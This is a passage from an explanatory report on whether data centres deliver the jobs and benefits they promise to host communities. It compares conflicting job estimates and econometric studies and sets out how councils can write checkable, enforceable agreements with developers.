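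Where a contract does set a minimum number of jobs, the company has good reason to choose one it is almost certain to exceed. According to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026), Meta expects to employ more than 300 people in El Paso, but it needs only 50 to keep its full incentives. It could therefore cut more than 80 per cent of the forecast jobs without penalty. Such a cut is possible because the El Paso arrangement can last 35 years, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that better technology could reduce the number of people a data centre needs.

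Low job requirements are normal in Texas. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, examined 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centres. The agreements guaranteed 465 jobs in total, or about 14 per data centre, and roughly half had no job requirement. A large data centre needs to create only 20 jobs to qualify for the state sales tax exemption, according to The Texas Tribune.

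A company can honestly forecast 300 jobs while agreeing to a minimum of 50, but only the minimum belongs in a council's calculation of what its tax break buys. A company confident in its forecast could agree to a minimum closer to it, so a refusal is some evidence that the forecast is not firm.

### 4.7 million jobs or 23,000?

National totals differ even more than local ones. A PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) study commissioned by the industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, estimated that data centres supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023, about 603,000 of them direct. Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) estimates that as few as 23,000 people had permanent data centre jobs in 2024. Food & Water Watch is an environmental group that wants a national moratorium on new data centres, so both sides have an interest in the result.

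Most of the 4.7 million jobs in PwC's estimate are indirect and induced jobs, the kind an input-output model produces. Removing them leaves 603,000 direct jobs, still 26 times the lower estimate. Food & Water Watch attributes this gap to PwC counting everyone in a government industry category called "Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services", which includes data centres but also businesses such as web hosting support and document scanning. In Virginia, the category includes a data labelling service and several cyber security firms. PwC also counted part-time jobs as whole jobs.

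The state figures support this criticism. Virginia had about a third of the country's data centre capacity in 2024 but only 4 per cent of the jobs in the category. PwC ranked Virginia ninth among states for data centre employment, with California, Texas and Florida in the top three places. Those are the three most populous states, so the ranking seems to reflect population more than data centres.

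Food & Water Watch used federal employment statistics to estimate that Virginia had 7,600 data centre workers. Since Virginia had about 33 per cent of national capacity, the group divided 7,600 by 0.33 to get a national total of 23,000. This assumes that other states employ as many people per megawatt as Virginia does. But Virginia has many large campuses, and smaller or older data centres elsewhere may need more people for the same amount of power, which would make 23,000 too low.

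The Virginia figure is also uncertain, but the alternatives still give national totals far below PwC's. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group whose sponsors include Amazon, counted 12,140 data centre workers in the state, though Food & Water Watch argues that this includes workers at other technology businesses. Scaled up in the same way, the council's count would give about 37,000 jobs nationally, or about 6 per cent of PwC's figure for direct jobs. The 9,395 jobs that operators reported to the state for the 2025 fiscal year would give about 28,000.

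Someone studying the digital economy might reasonably follow PwC's definition and count a software engineer in Seattle whose job may depend on a data centre in Virginia. The data centre's host should not count her, because she will never work there. Company totals have the same problem. Amazon told Skinner that its data centre investments supported more than 270,000 American jobs in a single year, but that figure includes construction workers, manufacturers, suppliers and local businesses, so a council can't use it to work out how many people will work in the finished building.

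### Checking a promise against a headcount

Public comparisons of promised and delivered jobs at individual data centres are rare. The Federation of American Scientists says it is unclear what share of the jobs at a completed project are in construction, operations or suppliers. Outsiders often can't investigate because most states that subsidise data centres don't name the recipients.

The closest thing to a statewide check comes from Virginia, where the economic development agency keeps a database of projects announced since 1990. Data centres in the database promised 5,400 permanent jobs in total, fewer than the 7,600 people that Food & Water Watch estimates were working in the industry by 2024. The comparison is loose, because the database may miss some data centres and later expansions, and a surplus at one site could hide a shortfall at another, but it fits a pattern in which companies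 promise few jobs and then deliver them.

The bigger risk for a host may be misunderstanding which jobs the company promised. Bloomberg, citing an April 2024 company report, reported in January 2025 that Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centres. Microsoft expected to have 791 full-time employees and contractors in its Texas facilities by the end of 2026. Part of the apparent increase of more than 140 per cent could come from counting contractors, if the earlier figure left them out.

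Projects of similar value can also come with very different job promises. Microsoft plans to employ up to 600 people at a $1 billion campus in La Porte, Indiana, according to Quartz, while the developer of a project of roughly the same value in Marysville, Ohio, estimates about 50. Microsoft may intend to expand, or the two companies may be counting different groups of workers. Neither number can be checked unless the company says which workers it includes and by what date it expects to employ them.

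Google's campus in Jackson County, Alabama, has operated since 2019, long enough to compare promised jobs with actual ones. When Google announced a $1.5 billion expansion in June 2026, it said that the campus already supported hundreds of full-time jobs and that the expansion would bring more than 1,000 contract jobs. It did not say how many people it employed there or how many permanent jobs the expansion would add. The jobs the campus "supports" could include jobs at suppliers, so the statement doesn't show whether Google has met any earlier forecast.

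Some hosts will have better information. Cedar Rapids requires its developer to certify the number of employees and their wages every year. In El Paso, Meta must file an employment report, and the city may inspect the site once a year with an escort. If someone requests Meta's documents under public records law, the company can mark some of them confidential, so the city may be able to check the headcount when residents cannot.

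### Who gets the jobs?

Even an accurate headcount doesn't show how many of the workers are local. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Skinner that companies like to hire nearby because it builds goodwill, but that they look elsewhere if they can't find the people they need.

Data centres often can't fill their permanent jobs with local people. In a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry research group, 51 per cent of data centre operators reported difficulty finding qualified candidates, according to Quartz. The worst shortages were in junior and mid-level operations jobs, followed by electrical and mechanical ones. A small town is unlikely to have many unemployed people who can maintain industrial cooling systems, and those who can probably already work for another local employer. The data centre may hire them away from that employer or bring in newcomers.

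New Mexico is putting more than $3 million of public money towards 95 hires at Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI data centre in Santa Teresa. That is over $31,000 per hire. D'Ammassa (2026), in *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa*, asked whether local residents were getting the jobs. Santa Teresa is a short drive from El Paso, Texas, so some workers could easily live and spend their wages in another state.

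Contractors also make jobs harder to count. An electrician who works full time at one data centre is as useful to the local economy as an employee who does the same job. But a specialist who visits several sites may be counted at each one and live in none of the host towns. A jobs clause that covers only direct employees avoids this double counting, but in Virginia it would leave out about half of the data centre workforce.

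Training could increase the share of jobs that go to local people. Oracle runs a trainee programme with mentors and practical work in its data centres, and Pitcock wrote that the first group in Abilene had exceeded expectations. He did not say how many trainees there were, how many Oracle had hired, or whether they lived in Abilene before the campus arrived.

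## Does the wider local economy gain jobs?

Input-output models leave out the jobs that other local employers lose, so they can't show whether the wider local economy gains jobs overall. Several teams of economists have estimated the net change by comparing American counties that gained a data centre with similar places that didn't. Their estimates for the same county could differ by tens of thousands of jobs.

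### Data centres go where jobs are already growing

Companies look for sites with power, fibre-optic cables and land, and the counties that have them tend to be growing anyway. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, found that private employment grew by 13.6 per cent between 2003 and 2007 in counties that later received their first large data centre, compared with 7.8 per cent in other counties. The future host counties were also about eight times larger and had higher wages.

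If two counties start with 100,000 jobs each, and employment grows by 2 per cent a year in one and 1 per cent in the other, the first will have about 5,300 more jobs after five years. If a data centre opened in the faster-growing county at the start, anyone who simply compared the two counties would credit it with all 5,300, even if it had created none.

This error can be large. Bahar and Wright first estimated that data centres raised private employment by 15 per cent, using a standard comparison that allowed for permanent differences between counties but not for different growth rates. When they matched each host with counties that had followed the same path beforehand, the estimate fell to about 4 per cent, a figure they have since replaced.

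### Comparing hosts with other counties

Difference-in-differences, the most common method, compares changes in employment rather than levels. If employment rises by 5 per cent in host counties after a data centre opens and by 3 per cent elsewhere over the same years, the method attributes the difference of 2 percentage points to the data centre. This works only if employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the data centre. Researchers can check whether the growth rates matched before the opening, but they cannot observe how employment in the host counties would have changed afterwards had the data centre not opened.

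Hicks applied this method to all 254 Texas counties from 2000 to 2024 in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, dating each data centre by its application for state tax relief. He found no statistically significant net job gain in the information sector, which covers data centres, telecommunications, publishing and film. Data-processing businesses within that sector gained an estimated 153 jobs per data centre, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The only clear gain was about 195 jobs in non-residential construction.

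Total employment was harder to study because the host counties had already been growing at a different rate from other counties. Hicks therefore used an event study, which follows employment quarter by quarter before and after each opening, and again found no net growth.

The event study found a lasting rise in jobs in one narrow category, computing infrastructure. Since the wider information sector did not grow, Hicks concludes that other information businesses in the same counties lost jobs. Some of the change may be due to jobs being reclassified. Nationally, telecommunications carriers have lost 294,000 jobs since 2010 while data processing has gained 256,000, and Hicks suspects that many of the same people now do similar work under a different industry code.

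Hicks's results don't establish his conclusion that the net gain in jobs is zero. An estimate of 153 would also be expected if a data centre employed about 150 people and displaced nobody. In a county with hundreds of thousands of jobs, normal fluctuations would hide a change that small. The Texas results are better evidence against the idea that a data centre attracts a cluster of technology employers, because a cluster should be large enough to detect.

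Hicks once wrote in a column for the Ball State Center for Business and Economic Research that large data centres might be an exception to his finding of no effect. The journal version of the Texas study, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026), published in November, does not support that exception. Neither large nor small data centres drew technology jobs to the area, probably because AI can be trained far from the people who use it. Jobs in the information sector and professional services rose only briefly before the data centres opened, and construction grew only for a short time.

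Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, used a similar before-and-after comparison nationwide and found a more favourable result. They compared counties that received their first data centre with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by about 0.9 per cent in the first three years and about 3.5 per cent in the long run, while building permits rose by 16.1 per cent. Yue told KERA News (*Are data centers actually going to help the economy?*, 2026) that the gains went beyond construction and seemed to grow over time.

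Job gains were concentrated in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by about 4.1 per cent. The effect in less populous counties was negligible, although Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, an account of the same research, adds that unemployment fell slightly in non-metropolitan counties. Yue attributes the difference to cities already having the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that a data centre needs, which keeps more of its spending nearby. Specialists who drive into a rural county for work may live and shop elsewhere, so they add little demand for new local businesses such as restaurants.

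Yue and Zeng measure effects from the arrival of a county's first data centre. Counties that attracted several data centres within five years of the first had larger gains than those with only one, so the long-run figure includes some of the effects of later arrivals. A host planning for a single building should expect a smaller gain.

### Comparing hosts with places that nearly got one

Bahar and Wright's newer method compares areas where a data centre opened with areas where a company announced one and then cancelled it. Companies had chosen both kinds of site, so both should have had the power, land and growth prospects that data centres need. The economists' revised summary for Brookings draws on about 1,500 data centres, 52 cancelled projects, and employment data from 2003 to 2024.

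In the decade after an area's first large data centre opened, employment rose by 56 per cent in data processing and by 43 per cent in telecommunications. Both industries are small, so these increases amount to roughly 100 to 200 jobs for a typical host, depending on the type of data centre. Only hosts of hyperscale data centres gained telecommunications jobs, because those campuses need high-capacity fibre connections and network operations centres.

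These figures replaced much larger ones in the May 2026 version of the paper, where Bahar and Wright estimated that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 per cent, or about 4,400 jobs at the median host. The revised text gives no percentage for total employment, so the two results are not directly comparable. But 100 to 200 jobs is close to the 50 to 200 operations staff they say a hyperscale campus typically employs, which leaves little room for spin-off jobs in those two industries. In *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, a note on their earlier results, Bahar and Wright (2026) attributed the gain in data-processing jobs to the operator's own staff.

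The method's weakness is that the comparison group is small, at 52 cancelled projects, and the reasons for cancelling may also affect local employment. If a project was cancelled because the area was short of power or its economy was weakening, employment there might have grown slowly even if the data centre had been built. The finished data centres would then look more beneficial than they were. A cancellation after local protests would distort the comparison less, unless the protests also kept out other employers.

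### Predicting where data centres would go

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to take the companies' choices out of the calculation. They used a shift-share instrument, a prediction of data centre growth based on older facts about each county and on growth elsewhere in the world. It works in three steps:

1. For each county, they measure how much the accumulated revenue of its data centres grew between 1995 and 2020, on a logarithmic scale.
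2. They predict this growth from two things: the county's distance from a long-haul fibre connection, multiplied by the growth of data centre revenue in China, and its 1980 share of the country's urban graduates, multiplied by the growth of data centre revenue in other foreign countries.
3. They test whether counties with more predicted growth in data centres also gained more jobs.

The last step estimates β in this equation:

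ΔY = β × ΔR + ε

Here ΔY is the change in the logarithm of employment, ΔR is the predicted growth in data centre revenue, and ε is everything else that affects employment. Alvarez and colleagues put β at 0.039. A ΔR of 1 means revenue grew about 2.7-fold, and growth of that size raised employment by about 3.9 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from outside the data-processing industry. By 2020, 7.6 per cent of counties had data centres. Their average ΔR was about 2.5, which implies roughly 10 per cent more jobs in the average host county.

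This result depends on the assumption that the distances and the 1980 share of graduates affected employment only through data centres, which is hard to believe of the graduates. Counties with many urban graduates in 1980 had other advantages over the next 40 years, such as software companies, universities and hospitals. The foreign revenue figures don't solve this problem, because in any one period they are the same for every county. All the differences in predicted growth between counties therefore come from the distances and the share of graduates, and the share of graduates is much the stronger predictor.

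The house price results give another reason for doubt. The estimate implies that data centres raised house prices in the average host by about 44 per cent of their 1995 level, equal to two-fifths of the total rise in the average county. Some of that effect may be real, but its size suggests that the method is also picking up the general boom in educated cities.

Alvarez and colleagues also ran a stricter test with state fixed effects, which compare each county only with others in the same state. The employment coefficient fell to 0.026 and was no longer statistically significant. With the usual margin of error, the true value could lie between about −0.005 and 0.057. That range includes both zero and the original estimate of 0.039, so the test weakens the finding but does not refute it.

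In a later version of the paper, Alvarez and colleagues replace the graduates with a better instrument, based on terrain that made long fibre routes cheap to build and on historical access points to the fibre network. They report that the new instrument does not systematically predict how counties were doing before data centres expanded, which is the check the old one needed. The effect on total employment is still positive, but the figures of 0.039 and 0.026 come from the first version and do not measure the size of the effect in the new one.

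### What the estimates mean in jobs

Two example counties help compare the studies. One is urban and has 366,000 private sector jobs, the median for counties with only colocation data centres in Bahar and Wright's May paper. The other is rural and has 13,000, which is typical of the counties in that paper that had no large data centre.

Another study gives its result per megawatt, which makes it easier to apply. *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026) reports that researchers at the MIT Center for Real Estate examined 1,584 data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023, and found that local employment had risen by around 2.74 jobs per megawatt of capacity after about three to five years. The table assumes a data centre of 100 megawatts.

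| Study | Urban county | Rural county | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 195 | 195 | Building jobs for each data centre, with no significant gain in information |
| Bahar and Wright for Brookings | 100–200 | 100–200 | Data processing and telecommunications at a typical host |
| MIT, in Corbett | 274 | 274 | All jobs after three to five years |
| Yue and Zeng | 15,000 | About 0 | All jobs in the long run |
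| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | 37,000 | 1,300 | All jobs, at average exposure in 2020 |
| The same, within states | 24,000 | 850 | As above, but not statistically significant |

The Brookings range is the same for both counties because applying a percentage to a tiny industry would be misleading. If a rural county had 30 data-processing workers, a 56 per cent rise would add only 17, fewer than a typical data centre employs. The figures for Alvarez and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they assume that the rural county has as much data centre activity as the average host and that the percentage effect is the same everywhere.

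### Are thousands of jobs plausible?

A gain of 15,000 jobs in an urban county is hard to reconcile with the number of people who work in data centres. If the county eventually attracted five large ones with 200 staff each, it would gain 1,000 direct jobs. Research on high-technology employers in general, cited by Bahar and Wright, suggests that each direct job supports about 2.5 others nearby. The total would be 3,500 jobs, less than a quarter of the estimate.

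Data centres could create jobs in other ways, through construction that may continue for years as a campus expands, and through tax revenue that lets a county hire teachers or cut taxes for other businesses. Both could matter in a place like Loudoun County, but in this example they would have to account for 11,500 jobs, and none of the studies shows that they do.

Yue and Zeng's estimate for metropolitan counties, a rise of 4.1 per cent over ten years, is only about 0.4 per cent a year, so a small error in the comparison could produce it. In Bahar and Wright's data, employment in future hosts had been growing almost 1.5 percentage points a year faster than elsewhere. If Yue and Zeng's hosts had also been growing faster by a similar amount, and their comparison failed to adjust for even three-tenths of that difference, the error alone would be as large as their estimate.

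The difference between urban and rural areas could arise because cities capture more of a data centre's spending, or because companies favoured cities that were about to grow for other reasons. In the MIT results, the new jobs were mainly in transport, warehousing and professional services. Employment in shops and restaurants changed little, although workers' spending should have had an effect there.

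The small estimates for a rural county are easier to believe, although "negligible" need not mean zero. A hundred new jobs would be less than 1 per cent of employment in a county with 13,000 private jobs, and a study could easily miss them. They would still matter to the people who got them, and a gain of that kind would fit the slight fall in unemployment that Yue and Zeng found. Rural hosts do not seem to gain many additional jobs at other businesses, though the industry continues to promise them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) credits one such centre with supporting 5,200 jobs, which is 40 per cent of all private employment in that county.

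### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures exposure to data centres. Hicks estimates the effect of each additional data centre, while Yue and Zeng estimate what happens after a county gets its first. If a county gained ten data centres and each brought 200 jobs, Hicks's method should give 200 and Yue and Zeng's could give up to 2,000. Alvarez and colleagues measure revenue accumulated over 25 years, so their figure describes the growth of a whole local industry.

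The studies also cover different industries. Bahar and Wright's 100 to 200 jobs are in the two industries closest to data centres, while Yue and Zeng count every job in the county. Both estimates could be right if most of the new jobs were outside those two industries, as Alvarez and colleagues' results imply. Hicks's Texas study casts some doubt on this because it found no net growth in total employment, though he had to use his less dependable method for that result.

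The choice of comparison probably matters most for the very large estimates. Ordinary counties may differ from hosts in ways nobody has measured, while places with cancelled projects at least passed a company's selection process. Bahar and Wright's results shrank when they changed their comparison and expanded their sample at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

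Location and period also affect the estimates. Hicks's Texas sample includes many sparsely populated counties. National samples are more urban, because data centres have tended to cluster where IT workers and fast internet connections already are, as NYU's *Inside the Urban Machine* found. Alvarez and colleagues' data start in 1995, when the commercial internet was new and a data centre had more reason to be near its customers. Hicks found larger employment effects in counties that got data centres earlier. He thinks installation may have become less labour-intensive, although the later counties also had less time to show an effect.

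On this evidence, a host that expects one data centre should plan for permanent gains in the low hundreds of jobs at most, close to the number of people who will work in the building. A large city might gain considerably more over time from several data centres, but estimates in the tens of thousands depend too much on the choice of comparison to use in a budget.

### Pay, house prices and electricity

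More jobs would help residents less if housing became more expensive while pay stayed the same. Bahar and Wright's revised results for Brookings show wages unchanged and house prices up by 2 to 5 per cent, or $6,000 to $15,000 on a $300,000 home. The increase benefits existing homeowners but harms people hoping to buy, and tenants may face higher rents with no rise in pay.

Yue and Zeng are more optimistic about pay, finding that wages rose by 5 per cent in the long run. Household income rose by only 1.9 per cent. Commuters may explain part of the gap, because they earn wages in the host county but live in another. Facilities run by major technology companies raised local wages more than facilities run by smaller companies.

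The tax records that Alvarez and colleagues used in their first version are based on where people live, so they don't count workers who commute in from elsewhere. Total wages rose by 5.9 per cent for each unit of exposure, but so did the number of tax returns, so the host gained earners without a rise in the average wage. Income from all sources rose by 8.2 per cent, so some of the gain probably went to people with businesses or investments.

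The effect on electricity prices is uncertain. Yue and Zeng found that retail prices rose by about 5 per cent after a data centre began operating, but they could measure this only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect. The first version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper also linked data centres to higher prices across the country, but the effect almost disappeared when they compared counties within the same state. In the later version, prices rose only some time after the data centres arrived, and withdrawals from public water supplies also increased.

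*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) compares whole states and reports the opposite effect. If residential demand stays the same, doubling data centre capacity lowers residential electricity prices by 3.5 per cent. Prices can fall because a power grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer can share them. But if the grid has no spare capacity, the utility must build more or buy scarce power to serve that customer, and everyone's price may rise. A state average can also hide an increase in one small territory.

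The state study uses prices up to 2024, so it misses much of the increase that the PJM grid's monitor measured in 2026. A host would learn more about how a new data centre will affect its bills from the utility's spare capacity and rules for dividing costs than from any national average.

### Will the new AI campuses be different?

Most of this evidence predates the largest AI campuses. The data in the first version of Alvarez and colleagues' study end in 2020, the MIT data end in 2023, and the data used by Hicks and by Bahar and Wright end in 2024. Most of the data centres in these studies were much smaller than a 1,000-megawatt campus, and many served nearby customers.

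A forecast of construction jobs based on the older data is probably too low, because a campus of eight buildings needs more workers than a single building, and for longer. A rural area is unlikely to have enough of these workers, so many will come from elsewhere and leave when construction ends. Participants in a Brookings discussion of rural data centres said that, among local workers, it is difficult to separate new jobs from moves within industries such as construction.

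The older data are more likely to make forecasts of permanent jobs too high. At the MIT rate of 2.74 jobs per megawatt, a 1,000-megawatt campus would add 2,740 jobs. This calculation assumes that employment rises in proportion to power, but one very large campus can share guards, managers and maintenance crews, while ten smaller sites would each have to hire their own. The large campus may also spend more of its budget on computers from outside the area.

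Location should push the results in the same direction. According to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026), most new sites are in rural areas, the kind of place where Yue and Zeng found the smallest gains. A rural council that applied their national average gain of 3.5 per cent to a county with 13,000 jobs would forecast 455 new jobs, although their estimate for less populous counties is close to zero.

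## What makes a promise to a host checkable and enforceable?

A council approves a data centre in one vote, but the jobs and payments the developer promised may fall due over the next 20 years. Until the vote, the council can refuse, which is expensive for a developer in a hurry. In St. Louis Magazine's *Experts urge communities to exercise their leverage when negotiating data center pitches*, Daniel Goetzel, a Harvard fellow who advises economic developers and investors, said that developers who want to move fast will consider forgoing tax incentives or adding a community benefits agreement late in the talks. Once the developer has its permit, the council has only the contract and whatever powers it kept. Economists call this a commitment problem. One side performs first and has to rely on the other to perform later, when breaking the promise may have become cheaper than keeping it.

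In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon gave a reason to think that hosts gain bargaining power over time. He was writing about foreign-owned mines and oil fields. A government has to offer good terms to attract a company, but once the company has dug a mine, it can't take it away. The government can then raise taxes or demand a new deal. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

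Suppose a company spends $500 million on a building that earns $60 million a year more than it costs to run. If the host adds $20 million a year in tax, the company still earns $40 million a year by staying. Had the host announced the same tax before construction, the company might have built elsewhere.

Data centres only partly fit this theory. The building and its power connection are sunk costs, but in many projects the servers are worth more, and the company decides every five years or so whether to buy new ones for the same site. A host can also come to depend on the company, as Loudoun County has. Developers know that a host may change local rules after they build, so they ask for contracts that freeze those rules. DeKalb and Lancaster both agreed to limits on applying later rules. A freeze removes much of the power Vernon expected a host to gain.

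### Frederick County's "Impairing Actions" clause

The agreement that Frederick County, Maryland, considered in September 2026 included an unusually strong freeze on the county's land-use rules. Catellus, the developer, offered $110 million in benefits, nearly 20 per cent less floor space and an 80 per cent cut in its use of drinking water. In return, according to Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026), the county could not have rezoned the land or made it less eligible for data centres for eight years, or up to 13 if the freeze was extended. The Frederick County Council had written those time limits into local law.

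The draft defined "Impairing Actions" as any county zoning, regulatory or legislative action that reduced the project's density, restricted its use or otherwise undermined the ability of the developer, Catellus, to build. According to the Federation of American Scientists, any such action would automatically have been a breach. Catellus's own deadlines would have paused while the restriction lasted. If the county had not remedied the breach within 60 days, Catellus could have sought damages after non-binding arbitration.

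If Frederick County had limited the site's diesel generators in the third year, it would have breached the agreement unless the limit was for health, safety or welfare reasons and applied county-wide. The county warned residents that it might then have to return funds and pay penalties. By that time it could have spent $30 million of the developer's money renovating a primary school. Regulating the project would have become more costly for the county as it spent the money.

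Catellus had a reasonable case for some protection. It already had similar rights on part of the land, and few companies would pay $110 million for a site that the next council could close to them. But the draft went further than a freeze, as the county also agreed not to hinder the project's applications and to pay for the legal defence of its approvals, according to WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026). Justia's *Lillian C. Blentlinger, LLC v. Cleanwater Linganore, Inc* summarises a 2017 ruling by Maryland's highest court that such an agreement is valid even if it brings the county no enhanced public benefit.

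The clause never took effect, because the county executive rejected the application. She also extended the county's pause on new data centre applications from the end of December to July 2027, according to *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer* (Gibson, 2026). If the agreement had been in force, the two sides might have had to argue over whether the longer pause was an Impairing Action.

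### The parts of a verifiable commitment

A checkable, enforceable promise has a measurable target, a way to check whether the company met it, and a consequence if it did not. In practice, such a promise needs about eight parts. For each part, the table gives one clause that has it and one that is weak on it, taken from the agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared. The St. Louis terms are not final.

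| Part | What it settles | A clause that has it | A weaker clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | How much, and by when | El Paso: 50 full-time employees | Marysville: about 50 jobs, as an estimate |
| Baseline | Compared with what | Lancaster: noise before construction | Pima County: water use like that of similar commercial buildings, with no figure |
| Measurement | What to record, and how often | St. Louis: yearly figures for electricity, waste heat and water | Festus: no continuing reports on water or energy |
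| Independent checker | Who confirms the figures | St. Louis: yearly noise report by a third party | Cedar Rapids: the company certifies its own headcount |
| Publication | Who can read them | St. Louis: tenants' names, unless national security prevents it | DeKalb: the developer can redact records |
| Automatic consequence | What follows a miss | Warrenton: missing jobs trigger higher payments | Pima County: talks, then non-binding mediation, over renewable energy |
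| Financial security | Where the money comes from | Lancaster: a letter of credit | St. Louis: no deposit or guarantee announced |
| Duty on later owners | Who owes it after a sale | St. Louis: agreement recorded against the property | Marysville: the seller is released once it gives notice |

Cash payments come closest to having all eight parts, because the amount and date are clear and a bank statement shows whether the money arrived. Promises about noise, power and jobs usually lack an outside check or any security.

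Someone independent needs to check that the company keeps its promises, but an agreement can easily leave this out. In Fayetteville, Georgia, complaints about low water pressure led to an investigation that found two industrial-scale connections at a QTS campus for which the company had not been paying. The connections had supplied 29 million gallons, according to *Community Benefit Agreements for Data Centers* (Lifton, 2026), an article for GatherGov, which sells local government tracking to developers. The details are disputed, but a target for water use is little help if the first sign of a breach is low water pressure in neighbours' homes. The World Resources Institute recommends regular audits by universities or non-profit organisations, and a public website with readings of water and power use.

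### What happens when a company falls short

El Paso, Warrenton, St. Louis, Marysville and Pima County each chose a different remedy, and the choice affects how much work a host must do to get its money.

El Paso can cut Meta's tax rebate if the company creates fewer jobs than it promised. The city already holds the money, so it does not need to sue. Its other main remedy is to end the agreement, but a city would hesitate to do something so drastic over a shortage of ten jobs. Both remedies lose their force when the rebates stop.

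Under Warrenton's terms, Crusoe must make higher payments in lieu of taxes if it misses its job minimum, but it has five years from each phase's occupancy certificate to reach that minimum. An operator could therefore run its first servers through their most valuable years, paying a quarter of the normal equipment tax, before anyone checked whether it had created the promised jobs.

St. Louis uses liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the contract and owed if a party breaks a stated promise. The developer must provide 25 jobs in the first year, 50 in the second and 100 a year after that, for 20 years in all, and owes $2,000 for each missing job. The city expects 200 jobs, but 150 of them would be in the Armory, a neighbouring building due to become offices. If the data centre employs only the other 50 people, the developer can't meet the 100-job minimum without the Armory jobs, so the final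 contract needs to state whether they count.

Starting in 2029, the developer also owes $15,000 for every $100,000 that yearly tax revenue falls below the forecast. The World Resources Institute describes this as effectively guaranteeing 15 per cent of the projected revenue. If revenue fell $10 million short, the developer would pay $1.5 million and the city, schools and other districts would lose the other $8.5 million. St. Louis can punish breaches of its permit conditions, such as those on noise and cooling, much more heavily by revoking the building's occupancy permit.

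Marysville can reclaim taxes through a clawback, a clause that makes a company repay or lose an incentive when it breaks a condition. If the data centre stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to 100 per cent of the taxes for the year of closure and the two years before. If it closed after 12 years of tax exemption, the clawback would cover only the last three. A lien similar to a mortgage secures the debt, so the city has a claim on the property even if the company has no cash. The clawback does not protect the city against missing jobs.

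**Pima County** has the weakest remedies of the five. Its agreement rules out specific performance (a court order to do what the contract requires) and consequential, incidental, special and punitive damages. The county could still sue for direct losses, but they would be hard to prove. If the developer replaced air cooling with a system that used more water, the main harm would be to a shared aquifer, and the county might struggle to show that it had lost any money. A fixed sum per gallon would have avoided that problem. Disputes over the renewable energy promise go to talks and non-binding mediation instead of court.

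The board approved this agreement by three votes to two near the end of a meeting of more than seven hours (AZ Luminaria, *Pima County supervisors approve agreement outlining Beale's commitments on Project Blue*, 2025). The board's chair, Scott (2025), called the document "binding" and "enforceable" in *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project*. Both words are legally accurate, since a court can hear most disputes under the agreement, but most residents would take them to mean that a judge could order the developer to keep its promises. The county was also negotiating from a weak position. Scott explained that some of the terms were meant for an agreement with the City of Tucson, which had declined to annex the site.

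### How large does a penalty need to be?

Suppose a company promises 100 jobs at $80,000 a year and fills only 80. It saves 20 × $80,000, or $1.6 million a year. If S is the saving, p the chance that the host detects the breach and F the penalty, breaking the promise stops paying when:

pF > S, or F > S ÷ p

If the host detects the breach half the time, the penalty F must exceed $1.6 million ÷ 0.5 = $3.2 million a year, or $160,000 for each missing job. The $1.6 million probably overstates the company's gain, because the company also loses the work the 20 people would have done. But a company that had automated that work would lose very little.

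Under the St. Louis terms, 20 missing jobs would cost $40,000, or one-eightieth of that penalty. A company that didn't need the workers would pay the $40,000 and save more than $1.5 million.

The St. Louis figure looks more sensible as compensation for the city's budget. The city's project summary, *Armory Innovation Data Center Project*, forecasts $1.4 million in earnings tax over ten years, or about $700 a year for each of the 200 permanent jobs. A payment of $2,000 per job would therefore more than cover the city's lost earnings tax, but it would do nothing for the person who didn't get the job.

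A host can't simply write a penalty of $160,000 per job into the agreement. American courts generally treat a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the likely loss as a punishment and refuse to enforce it. Better checking is one way to reduce the penalty needed. If a yearly payroll audit made detection certain, a penalty just above $1.6 million would be enough, half the earlier figure.

A host can also make tax relief conditional from the start, so that the company never earns the part linked to promised jobs that don't appear. El Paso's city and county incentives for the first phase are worth about $110 million, or $11 million a year if spread evenly over ten years. Withholding 29 per cent of one year's incentives would cost the company $3.2 million. A host that gives no tax relief has nothing to withhold, so it needs a letter of credit or a deposit instead.

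### Who can see the records, and who is bound by the promise?

All of these calculations depend on the host being able to find out what is going on. Confidentiality agreements can prevent this before a contract exists, and a board that doesn't know how much power and water a project is likely to need can't set a limit below that amount. In July 2025, Pima County (2025) told residents in a newsletter that its economic development department had signed such agreements over the project then known as Project Blue. As a result, neither the public nor the elected board knew who would use the buildings or how much power and water they were likely to need.

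Other clauses restrict access to records afterwards. In DeKalb, building plans are confidential, and the city must give the developer time to review any public records request. The developer can then redact documents or decline to release them. The developer also covers the city's costs if anyone sues over the records, which gives the city less reason to argue for disclosure. A company may have good reasons to hide its server designs, but a competitor would learn little from total water use and a headcount. The World Resources Institute suggests narrow, temporary protection for intellectual property and early land prices, and making all data on water and energy use public.

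A promise can also end up with a company that has no money to keep it. Developers often set up a separate company for each site. If that company signs alone, then sells the building or goes bankrupt, the host may hold a contract with an empty shell. Several hosts have allowed this to happen without their consent:

- In Marysville, the developer can transfer the agreement to affiliates, purchasers and lenders, and is released from liability once it gives notice.
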